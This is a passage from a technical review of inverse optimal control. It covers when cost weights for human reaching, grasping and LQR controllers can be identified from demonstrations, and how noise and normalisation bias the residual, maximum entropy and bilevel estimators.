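A good fit cannot justify these restrictions if the costs they exclude would fit equally well. Some combinations of restrictions can be tested. For the person with $h = 3$, assuming both a diagonal $Q$ and a zero terminal weight would give wrong gains near the end of the movement. Dropping the zero terminal weight would restore the perfect fit with the correct weights, but dropping the diagonal $Q$ instead would also restore it, with $q_{12} = 3$. We could not tell from the recordings which assumption to drop.

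## Proofs of how many demonstrations are needed, and how varied

Recording more movements can sometimes determine parts of the cost that the analyst would otherwise have to assume. The new movements help only if they impose conditions on the weights that the old ones did not, so variety matters more than number.

### Pooling the equations

Suppose that a person makes $D$ movements under the same cost. The first-order condition for movement $i$ is

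$$\Phi_i w + C_i^\top \nu_i = 0, \qquad i = 1,\dots,D .$$

The weights are the same in every equation, but each movement has its own multipliers, because these depend on the route, the start and the goal. Removing the multipliers from each equation separately leaves $M_iw = 0$, and stacking the results gives

$$M w = 0, \qquad M = \begin{bmatrix} M_1 \\ \vdots \\ M_D \end{bmatrix}.$$

A weight vector solves the stacked equations only if it solves the equations for every movement, so the candidate set is the intersection of the individual movements' candidate sets. With $r$ features, the weights are unique if the stacked matrix $M$ has rank $r-1$, even if no single movement's matrix $M_i$ has that rank.

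The one-joint cost with weights $(w_v, w_a, w_j) = (4, 5, 1)$ on velocity, acceleration and jerk is an example. Its two exponential modes have $\rho = 4$ and $\rho = 1$. A movement that contains only the mode with $\rho = 4$ gives

$$w_v - 4w_a + 16w_j = 0 ,$$

and one that contains only the mode with $\rho = 1$ gives

$$w_v - w_a + w_j = 0 .$$

Each equation leaves a plane of possible weights. The two planes meet in a line, which consists of the multiples of $(4, 5, 1)$.

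Adding the equations of different movements instead of stacking them would lose information, because only their sum would have to vanish. Pooling also assumes that the cost is the same for every movement. If each movement fits some weighting exactly but the pooled matrix has rank $r$, no single weighting explains them all.

Repeating the same noiseless movement adds a copy of a block already in $M$, so the candidate set does not change. When recordings are noisy, repetition improves the estimate of the movement. For linear programs, repetition cannot shrink the set of compatible costs, but Ahmadi and colleagues bound the error in estimating the decision. Their estimate from $K$ observations of one decision has an expected error of at most $2\sigma/\sqrt{K}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the expected squared size of the noise.

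All the repeats also share one estimated decision and one set of multipliers, which makes the problem much smaller. With 50 variables and 10,000 observations, the program took 8 seconds or less, whereas the standard formulation, which estimates a separate optimum for each observation, reached its time limit at 100 observations.

### How much a fixed control rule can reveal

A long recording can contain thousands of samples and still provide very few independent conditions. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) works out how few independent conditions a recording provides when the controller replans at every step. The controller plans $T$ steps ahead, applies only the first action, and then plans again from the new state. The analyst sees the states and the applied actions but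 not the rest of each plan.

The dynamics are linear with $n$ states and $m$ controls, and the analyst knows them and the planning horizon. The cost contains the usual quadratic terms and may also contain linear terms in the state and control. For a fixed horizon, the first action of the optimal plan is always

$$u = Fx + b ,$$

where the matrix $F$ and the offset $b$ depend on the cost but not on the current state. Without linear cost terms, $b$ is zero.

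Suppose that $p$ numbers in the cost are unknown after normalisation, and that the analyst has $K$ observed actions. Unique recovery then requires

$$p \le Km \qquad\text{and}\qquad p \le m(n+1) ,$$

and without linear cost terms the second bound tightens to $p \le mn$.

The bound $p \le Km$ holds because each action consists of $m$ numbers. The bound $p \le m(n+1)$ holds because every action comes from the same control rule, and $F$ and $b$ together contain only $m(n+1)$ numbers. Both proofs use the fact that a continuous map from a $p$-dimensional set into a lower-dimensional space must send some different costs to the same observations. For one state, one control and three unknowns, the rule is a straight line with a slope and an intercept, so no amount of data can determine all three unknowns.

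Passing these tests does not guarantee recovery. Suppose the analyst knows the quadratic terms but not the linear terms. There are $n+m$ unknowns, which never exceeds $m(n+1)$, so enough observed actions will satisfy both bounds. Yet the linear terms affect only the offset $b$, which has $m$ entries. One observed action determines $b$, and further actions add no information. The linear terms remain ambiguous, although every candidate consistent with $b$ predicts every action correctly.

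### States outside the affine hull

Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil prove that a new observation can narrow the candidates only if its state lies outside the affine hull of the earlier states, which is the smallest flat space that contains them all. The affine hull is a line for two different states, and a plane for three states that do not lie on one line.

The proof is short. If the new state lies in the hull, then for some numbers $\mu_t$

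$$x_K = x_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{K-1} \mu_t\,(x_t - x_0) .$$

Because the control rule is a linear function plus a constant, the new action is the same combination of the earlier actions:

$$u_K = u_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{K-1} \mu_t\,(u_t - u_0) .$$

Any cost that reproduces the earlier actions therefore also reproduces the new one, so the new observation cannot rule it out. Without linear cost terms, $b = 0$ and the rule passes through the origin. The analyst then already knows the action at every state in the linear span of the earlier states, so a new state is useful only if it lies outside that span.

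The result also combines the two counting bounds. If the observed states have an affine hull of dimension $d$, then $d+1$ of them contain all the information in the data, so recovery requires $p \le m(d+1)$. For a point mass, whose state consists of position and velocity, three states not on one line determine the whole rule, and all other exact observations at the same planning horizon are redundant.

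Leaving the hull is necessary but not always sufficient, because a change to the cost that leaves $F$ and $b$ unchanged is invisible from every state. Where two candidate rules do differ, distance matters. If both fit the data and their gain matrices differ by $\Delta F$, their actions at a state $x$ differ by at most

$$\|\Delta F\| \times \text{distance from } x \text{ to the hull} .$$

A state barely outside the hull satisfies the theorem but may provide a difference too small to measure.

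### Useful predictions from the wrong cost

Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil test their method on a unit point mass sampled every 0.2 seconds. The true state weight matrix has diagonal entries 2 and 0.8 and off-diagonal entry 0.25. The control weight is known, there are no linear terms, and the controller plans 10 steps ahead. From eight consecutive states and actions, the method returns a matrix $\hat Q$ whose distance from the true one is 0.24, about 11% of the true matrix's size.

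The planning horizon is then changed to 4 or 2 steps, and the first action is predicted at 1,000 new states. One comparison method fits the control rule directly to the data, and another infers a cost but treats the eight actions as parts of one long plan. In the noisy condition, the noise has a standard deviation of 5% of the typical action. The table gives the mean errors.

| Method | Exact data, horizon 4 | Exact data, horizon 2 | Noisy data, horizon 4 | Noisy data, horizon 2 |
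|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred cost with replanning | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Inferred cost, one long plan | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Direct fit of the control rule | 0.70 | 1.86 | 0.68 | 1.84 |

$Q$ could not be recovered uniquely here, because the symmetric matrix has three unknown entries but $mn = 2$. The first two states already span the plane, so with exact data the remaining six observations added no information. The error of 0.24 therefore depends on which of many equally good matrices the numerical search reached. The errors in predicted actions fell slightly when the data were noisy, which also suggests that ambiguity rather than noise limited the method.

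The ambiguity is mostly in the off-diagonal entry, as it was for the point mass with an infinite horizon. For the true cost, the standard formulas give gains of 3.73 on position and 3.62 on velocity at horizon 10. Raising the off-diagonal entry from 0.25 to 0.42 changes $Q$ by 0.24 but these gains by about 0.1% or less. At horizon 2, the same change raises the position gain from 1.95 to 2.32 and the velocity gain from 2.97 to 3.07. The resulting errors would be about a fifth as large as those of the directly fitted rule, which agrees well with the reported errors of 0.38 and 1.86.

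Direct fitting does badly here because the horizon changes. On exact data it finds the rule that is correct for every state at horizon 10, but it cannot adjust that rule to a shorter horizon. An inferred cost can be useful for making this adjustment even when it is wrong. To find the true $Q$, it is better to record the controller at horizon 2 as well. The two horizons together give four gains for three unknowns, and the gains at horizon 2 are sensitive to the entry that is hard to determine from horizon 10.

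### Tracking an unknown target

When a controller works towards a fixed end time instead of replanning over a constant horizon, its rule changes at every step, so it can reveal more. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* considers such a controller with an unknown target $d$ and the cost

$$\sum_k (x_{k+1}-d)^\top Q\,(x_{k+1}-d) + u_k^\top R\,u_k .$$

At each time step, the states of all demonstrations form the columns of a matrix, with a row of ones added underneath. The central condition is that this matrix must have rank $n+1$ at every step, which requires at least $n+1$ demonstrations, or five for a two-link arm with four state variables. The row of ones accounts for the offset caused by the unknown target. Geometrically, the states at each step must not all lie in an affine subspace of dimension less than $n$.

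If the condition holds, the demonstrations determine the rule $u_k = F_kx_k + b_k$ at every step. The theorem shows that this sequence of rules determines $Q$ and $R$ up to a common factor. It also assumes known, controllable dynamics, a known horizon of at least $2n$ steps, and a condition that excludes certain combinations of cost and dynamics. The final state has the same weight matrix as the other states, which removes the shaping ambiguity.

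The changing rule is particularly helpful for finding the target $d$, which enters the cost through the linear term $q = -Qd$. Once $Q$ and $R$ are known, the offset at the last step gives $B^\top q$, the one before it adds $B^\top A^\top q$, and earlier steps add terms with higher powers of $A^\top$. Together, these determine $q$ if the system is controllable. The replanning controller has the same offset at every step, so it gives only $m$ numbers about its linear terms. Even with a changing rule, the data determine only those components of the target that $Q$ penalises.

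Random starting states satisfy the rank condition with probability one, provided their distribution extends in every direction. They can still be a poor experimental design, because starting positions a millimetre apart also have full rank, but the resulting movements may differ by less than the measurement noise.

Longer recordings cannot make up for poorly chosen starting states, at least without random disturbances. The same rule and the same dynamics act on every demonstration at each step, so if the starting states lie in a common plane, the demonstrations' states also lie in a common plane at every later step. The person has to give a demonstration that starts outside the plane of the earlier starting states.

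### One demonstration can be enough

The $n+1$ demonstrations are enough for that proof, but other methods do not need to reconstruct the whole rule. *3DIOC* (Qu, He and Duan, 2024) recovers $Q$ and $R$ from one optimal trajectory. It treats the dynamics as unknown, so it also needs a second trajectory with varied inputs. The second trajectory need not be optimal, because it is used only to learn how the system responds.

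The varied trajectory's overlapping windows of length $L$, placed side by side, must form a matrix of rank $mL+n$. Any possible movement of that length is then a linear combination of these windows, so they can replace a model of the dynamics. In the paper's simulation, with $m=2$ controls, $n=3$ states and windows of $L=11$ steps, the required rank is 25. The varied trajectory needs at least 35 steps to provide 25 windows, and the one used has 50.

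The optimal trajectory then gives linear equations for the entries of $Q$ and $R$. With $m$ controls and $s$ measured outputs, the two symmetric matrices have

$$\tfrac12\left(m^2 + m + s^2 + s\right)$$

different entries. The coefficient matrix must have a rank one less than this, which leaves only the common scale undetermined. Each time step contributes $m$ rows. In the simulation there are two controls and three outputs, so the matrices have nine entries and the eight unknown ratios need at least four steps. This count excludes the initial part of the recording, which the method uses to determine the starting state.

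The replanning controller, by contrast, follows a constant rule. With three states, two controls and no linear cost terms, that rule provides only $mn = 6$ numbers, so it could never determine the same eight ratios. A changing rule has no such fixed limit, because each step can give information about a different part of the remaining plan.

If the optimal recording is too short, an estimated cost can reproduce it exactly and still predict a different movement over a longer horizon. Qu and colleagues suggest that a system could conceal its cost by keeping its horizon below the minimum. That protects it from an observer with one recording, but recordings from other starting states could supply the missing equations.

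Their bound on how much noisy data can change the estimate is inversely proportional to the gap between the two smallest singular values of the coefficient matrix. Rescaling the matrix should not affect the bound, so the gap between the squares of these values would be the more natural denominator.

### When the cost functions themselves are unknown

So far the analyst knows the features and has to find only their weights. *An analytical approach to the problem of inverse optimization* (Terekhov, Pesin, Niu and colleagues, 2010) proves a uniqueness theorem for a much less restricted problem, in which the form of each cost term is unknown, and applies it to human grasping, where several fingers share a load. When the form is unknown, no finite number of grasps is enough to determine the cost.

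Suppose a person chooses finger forces $x_1, \dots, x_N$ to minimise $g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_N(x_N)$ subject to $k$ linear constraints, where each function $g_i$ is unknown. The theorem assumes that there are at least two constraints, that the problem does not split into independent parts, and that the optimal solutions cover a smooth surface of dimension $k$. The functions are then unique over the observed range of forces, except for a common factor and terms that the constraints keep constant.

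Take three fingers that press on a bar at positions $-1$, 0 and 1. The task sets the total force $x_1+x_2+x_3$ and the turning moment $x_3-x_1$. Moving one unit of force from each outer finger to the middle one changes neither the moment nor, once the middle finger takes both units, the total. At the optimum this shift must not change the cost, so

$$g_1'(x_1) - 2g_2'(x_2) + g_3'(x_3) = 0 .$$

If the experimenter changes only the total force and keeps the moment at zero, a cost of squared forces and a cost of fourth powers both predict three equal forces, so no range of total forces can distinguish them. But with a total force of 3 and a moment of 1, the middle finger's force is 1 for the squared cost and about 1.14 for the fourth-power cost.

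Varying both the total and the moment lets the outer forces $x_1$ and $x_3$ vary independently. Suppose another set of functions $h_i$ fits all the same grasps. Since $x_2$ determines both $g_1'(x_1)+g_3'(x_3)$ and $h_1'(x_1)+h_3'(x_3)$, the second sum must be a function of the first if $g_2'$ is strictly increasing. Because $x_1$ and $x_3$ vary independently, that function must be a straight line. The $h_i$ can therefore differ from the $g_i$ only by a common factor and linear terms.

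If the experimenter already knew that the costs were squared forces, only the three weights would be unknown, and two suitable grasps would determine their ratios. The grasps would need different ratios of moment to total force, because doubling both the moment and the total force would double all three forces and repeat the same equation.

| Result | What is unknown | Fewest demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
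| Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil | $p$ cost parameters, constant rule | One, if it contains enough different states and $p$ is within the bounds |
| LQR tracking | $Q$, $R$ and the target, changing rule | $n+1$ |
| Qu and colleagues | $Q$, $R$ and the dynamics, changing rule | One optimal trajectory and one varied trajectory |
| Terekhov and colleagues | Entire cost functions | A continuous surface of optimal solutions |

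Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs*, study large populations in which each member's cost depends partly on the population average. They prove that different costs can produce the same trajectories from all starting conditions, so some ambiguities remain however many demonstrations are observed. They also prove that if the populations' starting averages span the state space, their final averages do too, so $n$ suitable populations cover every direction at both the start and the end.

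One member of their family is simple enough to check without a population. If the controls are the velocities and $Q = R$, every positive definite $R$ gives the same optimal movement. This is an extreme case of separability, and demonstrations from new starting points cannot help identify $R$.

### Choosing the next demonstration

For the replanning controller, Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil recommend taking new observations outside the current affine hull. The pooled matrix gives a more general criterion that also accounts for size. Let $\sigma_2$ now be the second-smallest singular value of the pooled matrix. With exact data, the weights are unique if $\sigma_2$ is positive, and a larger $\sigma_2$ makes them less sensitive to noise of a given size.

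The smallest non-zero singular value can be misleading until the matrix reaches rank $r-1$. With three features and one independent equation, for example, the only non-zero singular value may be large even though a plane of weights still fits. Counting singular values from the smallest up, including zeros, avoids this mistake.

A single joint without gravity or friction makes a convenient example. Let the features be squared acceleration, torque and jerk, with true weights of 0.6, 10 and 1, and let the joint's moment of inertia $I$ be 0.2 kg m². Each recording reveals only the sum $S = w_a + I^2w_\tau$ relative to the jerk weight. To put the features on a similar scale, use $0.04\,w_\tau$ as the torque unknown. After scaling, each recording contributes one row:

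$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & I^2/0.04 & -S \end{bmatrix} .$$

The next table compares possible second recordings. The error column assumes independent errors of 0.05 in the two measured sums.

| Second recording | Moment of inertia | $\sigma_2$ | Typical error in the torque weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same movement, same load | 0.20 | 0 | Unlimited |
| Very light object | 0.21 | 0.05 | 170% |
| Medium object | 0.30 | 0.46 | 14% |
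| Heavy object | 0.40 | 0.75 | 6% |

All three objects make the weights identifiable, but the lightest is useless for estimating them at this noise level. A much heavier object might make the estimates worse if it changed the person's cost, for example by making them concentrate on keeping hold of it.

An experimenter can apply the same calculation to a task with many features. The right singular vector $v$ for $\sigma_2$ is the change in weights that the existing data constrain least. For each possible new task, the experimenter predicts the movement with the current weights, builds the matrix $M_{\text{new}}$ from it, and computes $\|M_{\text{new}}v\|$. A task with a high value would help determine the weights along $v$, but the experimenter should confirm that $\sigma_2$ of the enlarged matrix also rises, because another combination of weights may be almost as poorly determined.

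Varying the start and goal changes the postures and, for an arm with several joints, how joint movement relates to hand movement. Varying the duration changes the balance between acceleration and jerk, and adding a load separates torque from acceleration. If the final penalty is the likely source of ambiguity, a new goal or a free final position may help more than another route to the same endpoint.

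Before comparing tasks, the experimenter should scale the features to comparable ranges and the rows to the same noise level, because a change of units could otherwise alter the ranking. Repeating all the movements $D$ times multiplies every singular value by $\sqrt D$ without removing any ambiguity, so it is better to average the repeats of each task for this calculation.

The prediction step depends on weights that the experiment has not yet identified. If several quite different weight vectors fit the existing recordings, the experimenter can repeat the calculation with each and choose a task that works reasonably well for all of them. The experimenter can also check a task more directly by simulating it with each vector and comparing the resulting movements. If the largest difference between them is below the measurement error, recording that task once is unlikely to help, whatever its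 rank.

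## Statistical analysis of noisy demonstrations

People do not repeat a reach exactly, and sensors add errors. To estimate weights from such data, the analyst needs a model of the noise as well as a list of features. The noise model affects how accurate the estimates are and sometimes which weights are identifiable.

### Likelihood curvature and feature covariance

Call a combination of start, goal and duration a setting. In setting $s$ the maximum entropy model, with its normalising factor written out, is

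$$p_s(z \mid w) = \frac{\exp\left(-w^\top\phi(z)\right)}{Z_s(w)}, \qquad Z_s(w) = \int \exp\left(-w^\top\phi(z)\right)dz ,$$

where the integral runs over all feasible trajectories. For demonstrations $z_1,\dots,z_D$ in settings $s_1,\dots,s_D$, the log-likelihood is

$$L(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^D \left[w^\top\phi(z_i) + \log Z_{s_i}(w)\right] .$$

Differentiating $\log Z_s$ once gives minus the mean of the features under the model, and differentiating it again gives their covariance. Hence

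$$\nabla L = \sum_i \left(\mathrm{E}_{s_i}[\phi] - \phi(z_i)\right), \qquad -\nabla^2 L = \sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_{s_i}(\phi) .$$

At the best weights, the model's predicted features therefore match the recorded ones when summed over all settings. The second equation gives the curvature of the log-likelihood. For a change $v$ in the weights, the size of the curvature is the variance of $v^\top\phi$ within each setting, summed over the settings. It is zero only if $v^\top\phi$ is constant across the feasible trajectories within each setting. In that case, adding any multiple of $v$ to the weights leaves all probabilities unchanged. If no nonzero $v$ has this property, the log-likelihood is strictly concave and the weights are identifiable.

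The constant may differ between settings. For example, net work on a frictionless arm is fixed within each setting but varies across a mixed set of recordings, because lifting the hand takes more net work than lowering it. An analyst who calculated the covariance over the whole set would mistake differences between tasks for information about the person's cost.

For two features, take one setting and scale both features to have a standard deviation of 1 under the model. If their correlation is $\rho$ and $D$ is large, the covariance of the estimated weights is approximately

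$$\frac{1}{D(1-\rho^2)}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -\rho \\ -\rho & 1 \end{bmatrix} .$$

For $\rho = 0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\rho^2)$ is about 50. Each estimated weight has about 50 times the variance it would have with uncorrelated features, so the analyst needs about 50 times as many demonstrations for the same accuracy, for example 1,000 instead of 20.

The correlation roughly halves the variance of the sum of the two weights, to $2/(D(1+\rho))$, but multiplies the variance of their difference by 100. The data therefore determine how much the person penalises the two features together, but provide little information about how the penalty is divided between them.

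With more than two features, correlation among them multiplies the variance of a feature's estimated weight by $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of that feature's variance that a linear combination of the others can explain. Pairwise correlations can be moderate even when this factor is large. Suppose that a third feature is the sum of two independent features of equal variance, plus independent variation with 1% of the sum's variance. No two features have a correlation above 0.71, but the variance of the third weight rises about 100-fold.

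### What determines the scale

Computing $Z_s$ exactly is rarely possible for continuous movements. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, approximate it by expanding the objective to second order around the demonstration, which turns the integral into a Gaussian one. They work with rewards, so the signs change for costs. Let $d$ be the number of control values in the trajectory, and let $g$ and $H$ be the gradient and Hessian of the cost with respect to them. Then

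$$\log p \approx -\tfrac12\, g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac12\log|H| - \tfrac d2\log 2\pi .$$

The first term favours costs for which the demonstration is nearly a minimum, and the second favours costs that rise steeply around it. The approximation depends only on the cost near the demonstration, so a driver who chooses a poor route but takes each corner well can still provide useful data.

Multiplying all weights by $c$ multiplies both $g$ and $H$ by $c$. The part of the log-likelihood that depends on $c$ is

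$$-\tfrac c2\, g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac d2\log c ,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives the best scale:

$$c^* = \frac{d}{g^\top H^{-1} g} .$$

For a quadratic cost, $\tfrac12 g^\top H^{-1}g$ is exactly the amount by which the demonstration's cost exceeds the minimum. The scale therefore measures how close the demonstration is to optimal. For two torques over 100 steps, $d$ is 200. An excess cost of 0.5 gives $c^* = 200$, and an excess of 0.05 gives 2,000. (If the task fixes the goal, $g$, $H$ and $d$ should cover only the directions in which the controls can still vary.)

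For a perfect demonstration, $g$ is zero and the estimated scale of the weights diverges. Normalising the weights prevents this but can hide an ambiguity. Along the cubic path from the acceleration–jerk example, $g$ is zero for every ratio of the two weights, so only $\tfrac12\log|H|$ distinguishes the ratios. If the weights must sum to one, the estimator returns the ratio that maximises $|H|$, which depends on the units of the features.

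Some models include a separate temperature $\tau$ and make the probability proportional to $\exp(-J/\tau)$. The data then determine only $w/\tau$, so the scale of $w$ is again arbitrary. Levine and Koltun in effect set $\tau = 1$. An analyst can instead normalise the weights and estimate $\tau$, but cannot estimate both $\tau$ and the scale of the weights.

Comparing scales between people is risky in either case, because the model treats sensor error as a departure from optimality. Suppose a person moves optimally but the recorded controls have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gradient at the recording is $He$, where $e$ is the error, and the estimated scale is about $1/\sigma^2$ divided by the mean eigenvalue of $H$. Halving $\sigma$ would make the same person's weights appear four times as large.

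### Scatter can reveal weights that the average movement cannot

In a separable problem, the optimal path does not depend on the relative weights of the separate parts. The scatter around that path does depend on them in the maximum entropy model. If horizontal and vertical jerk have weights $w_x$ and $w_y$, the deviations in the two directions have covariances $(w_xH_0)^{-1}$ and $(w_yH_0)^{-1}$, with the same matrix $H_0$ for both. The variances therefore satisfy

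$$\frac{\sigma_y^2}{\sigma_x^2} = \frac{w_x}{w_y} .$$

If the hand's position scatters by 3 mm horizontally and 6 mm vertically at the same moment of the movement, the implied weight on horizontal jerk is four times that on vertical jerk. Repeated reaches make this ratio estimable, although they would add no information if the data were exact and the movement optimal. Many repeats are needed to estimate a variance. With 20 reaches and one deviation measured per direction in each, the standard error of the ratio is around 45%, though using several independent deviations from each reach would reduce it.

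The same principle can distinguish a $u^2$ penalty from a $u^4$ penalty when zero control is always optimal. The $u^2$ penalty produces a normal distribution of controls around zero, while the $u^4$ penalty produces one with a flatter top and thinner tails.

But these inferences depend on a correct noise model. Suppose the person weights both directions equally and scatters by 3 mm in each, but the camera adds a vertical error of 5.2 mm. The total vertical scatter is then 6 mm, and the analyst again infers a ratio of 4. The average path fits perfectly under either ratio, so checking its fit would not reveal the mistake. Turning the camera by 90 degrees would reveal it, because the extra scatter would turn with the camera. The timing of the errors can also help distinguish the person's scatter from the camera's. Under a jerk cost, deviations should be smooth and develop over many samples,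 whereas camera errors are often nearly independent from one sample to the next.

### Why residual estimation is fragile

Residual estimation has a more basic difficulty with noise, because the optimality conditions contain high derivatives of the movement. In the one-joint example they contain the fourth and sixth. Take a minimum-jerk reach of 30 cm in 1 second, sampled every 0.01 seconds with independent position errors of 0.1 mm. The fourth difference combines five samples with coefficients 1, −4, 6, −4 and 1, whose squares sum to 70, and divides by $\Delta t^4$. Its noise is therefore

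$$\frac{\sqrt{70}\times 10^{-4}}{(0.01)^4} \approx 84{,}000\ \text{m/s}^4 .$$

The true fourth derivative never exceeds 108 m/s⁴. Lower derivatives are less affected:

| Derivative of position | Largest true value | Noise in the raw difference |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 0.56 m/s | 0.014 m/s |
| Acceleration | 1.7 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² |
| Jerk | 18 m/s³ | 450 m/s³ |
| Fourth derivative | 108 m/s⁴ | 84,000 m/s⁴ |

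In the sixth difference the noise is about 3 billion m/s⁶, while the true value is zero.

Position noise can make the estimated weights systematically wrong as well as imprecise. The true cost here is pure jerk, but if the weights are non-negative and sum to one, an estimator that minimises the mean square of $w_aq^{(4)} - w_jq^{(6)}$ will put all the weight on acceleration, because that avoids the noisier sixth difference. Pure jerk would leave a smaller residual than pure acceleration only if the position noise were below about 2 picometres, much less than the width of an atom. If the analyst measures time in milliseconds instead of seconds, the relative size of the two noise terms reverses and the same recording gives pure jerk. That is correct in this case, but the estimator would give the same answer for a person who minimised acceleration.

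In practice, one would filter the data before taking sixth differences. An ideal low-pass filter at 5 Hz would reduce the noise in the fourth derivative to about 10 m/s⁴, which is usable. The noise in the sixth derivative would still be about 8,400 m/s⁶, compared with a true value of at most 1,200 m/s⁶ for a movement with $kT = 3$. The filter would also blur the start and end of the reach.

Smoothing can bias the estimated cost weights. A quintic smoothing spline consists of fifth-degree polynomials, whose sixth derivative is zero. A pure jerk cost therefore leaves no residual between samples, whatever cost the person had.

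These numbers greatly understate the quality of the recording. Changing $kT$ from 1 to 10 moves the predicted hand position by up to 4.7 mm, which is 47 times the error in a single sample. Bilevel estimation compares positions directly, so it can use this difference.

One can see the relation between the three families of estimators by following a small error $e$ in the recorded controls. Near the optimum, the gradient is $g \approx He$, and each family penalises it differently:

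| Estimator | Penalty on the gradient | The same penalty in terms of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | $g^\top g$ | $e^\top H^2 e$ |
| Maximum entropy | $g^\top H^{-1}g$, with a correction for $\lvert H\rvert$ | $e^\top H e$ |
| Bilevel | $g^\top H^{-2}g$, approximately | $e^\top e$ |

Because $H$ depends on the weights, weights that give a flatter cost can reduce a residual estimator's penalty without bringing the predicted movement closer to the recorded one. The maximum entropy correction fixes this if people deviate less in directions where deviations raise the cost more. If the sensor errors are independent and have equal variance, the bilevel penalty is the appropriate one.

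### What more data can and cannot correct

In *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015) distinguish two kinds of consistency. An estimator is estimation consistent if its parameters converge to the true ones as the amount of data grows, assuming that the model is right and the parameters are identifiable. It is risk consistent if its prediction error converges to the lowest value the model allows, even if the model is wrong. They prove that minimising KKT residuals, as Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd proposed, guarantees neither for convex problems. They attribute this to the fact that the residual measures how suboptimal the observed decision is, while noise displaces the decision itself.

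A one-variable example shows the bias. A person chooses a position $x$ to minimise $w x^2 + (x-u)^2$, a compromise between staying at zero and reaching a target $u$. The true $w$ is 1, so the best position is $u/2$. The targets are 20 cm to the left or right, the person moves 10 cm, and the recorded position $y$ has an error with standard deviation 5 cm. Setting the derivative to zero gives the residual $(1+w)y - u$, and minimising its mean square over unlimited data gives

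$$1 + \hat w = \frac{\mathrm{E}[uy]}{\mathrm{E}[y^2]} = \frac{200}{100+25} = 1.6 .$$

The estimate converges to 0.6 instead of 1. Bilevel estimation compares $y$ with the predicted position $u/(1+w)$ and converges to 1. Residual estimation also converges to 1 if the weights sum to one, because the residual is then $y - (1-w)u$ and its error no longer depends on the weights. Aswani and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't imply that residual estimation is biased in every problem, and whether it is biased can depend on how the weights are normalised.

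According to Aswani and colleagues, the discrepancy matters most when the optimum lies on a constraint boundary, such as when a torque is at its limit. In their simulated linear program, where nearly all optima lie on the boundary, the KKT method's average error was 0.87 with 10 observations and still 0.82 with 1,000. For a quadratic program with more interior optima, the error fell from 0.51 to 0.02.

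They also compared predictions of real thermostat settings in a university building. With 1,000 observations, the mean squared error was 2.22 squared degrees Fahrenheit for the KKT method and 1.31 for their own estimator, which minimises the distance between observed and predicted decisions. The comparison does not show whether either method found the occupants' true preferences.

They prove that their bilevel estimator is consistent under conditions that include identifiability, meaning that any wrong parameter must predict different decisions for a set of inputs that occurs with positive probability. The optimisation is NP-hard in general, and their enumeration algorithm is practical only for about four or five parameters.

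More recent work obtains consistency with convex optimisation, which avoids local minima. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* considers random disturbances to the movement but assumes exact recordings. For a candidate running cost $\ell$, discount factor $\alpha$ and function $V$ that represents the future cost from each state, it defines the gap

$$\psi(x,a) = \ell(x,a) + \alpha\,\mathrm{E}\left[V(x_{\text{next}})\right] - V(x) .$$

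If the gap is never negative and is zero at the state–action pairs the person visits, the observed behaviour is optimal for $\ell$. The method chooses weights and a polynomial $V$ that minimise the average gap on the data while keeping the gap non-negative everywhere. A further constraint requires the integral of $\psi$ over all states and actions to be at least 1, which excludes costs that make every action optimal.

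In *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026) extend this to noisy recordings whose noise distribution the analyst knows, for example from calibrating the sensors. The method needs only averages of powers and products of states and actions, so it can correct these averages for noise before estimating the weights. It also uses the dynamics to improve the averages. In the target example, subtracting the noise variance of 25 from the mean of $y^2$, which is 125, would give the correct estimate, $200/100 - 1 = 1$.

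Both papers prove that the average gap tends to zero as the number of demonstrations and the polynomial degrees grow, so the observed behaviour becomes optimal under the estimated cost. The estimated weights need not approach the true ones. For the single joint with acceleration and torque costs, the theorem would hold whether the estimator put all the weight on acceleration or all of it on torque. The 2025 paper states that the normalised weights converge if they are unique, but leaves the conditions for uniqueness to future research. It also proves that an estimate of the control rule can converge to the person's rule on the observed states, even when the weights do not converge.

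A test by Wang and colleagues shows how accurately the weights can be estimated when uniqueness is not a problem. It uses a linear system with two states, one control and three weights, one on each squared variable. The demonstrator's feedback rule has two gains, just enough to determine the two ratios among the weights. With 256 noisy ten-step trajectories, the errors in the two state weights had standard deviations of 0.0065 and 0.0115 over 100 trials, after scaling each weight vector to unit length.

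### Rescaling, penalties and merged features

Rescaling the features is sensible but solves only a numerical problem. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.99 and one is in squared degrees instead of squared radians, so its standard deviation is 3,283 times that of the other. The largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix is then about 540 million times the smallest. Giving both features a standard deviation of 1 reduces this ratio to 199. The remaining ratio is due to the correlation, which does not depend on the units.

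Penalties make the estimate unique by favouring some weight vectors over others. A ridge penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the fitting error, while a sparsity penalty adds a multiple of the sum of their absolute values and tends to set some weights to zero. *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) uses a sparsity penalty to select features for robot movements. The nonlinear version of Levine and Koltun's method uses a related prior that favours rewards depending on few features.

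The single joint with a moment of inertia of 0.2 kg m² shows what such penalties do. Its recordings determine only $w_a + 0.04\,w_\tau$ relative to the jerk weight. If this sum is 1 and the true weights are $w_a = 0.6$ and $w_\tau = 10$, weak penalties select the following:

| Penalty | $w_a$ | $w_\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, torque in newton-metres | 0.998 | 0.04 |
| Ridge, features rescaled to equal size | 0.5 | 12.5 |
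| Sparsity, torque in newton-metres | 1 | 0 |
| Sparsity, torque in newton-centimetres | 0 | 25 |

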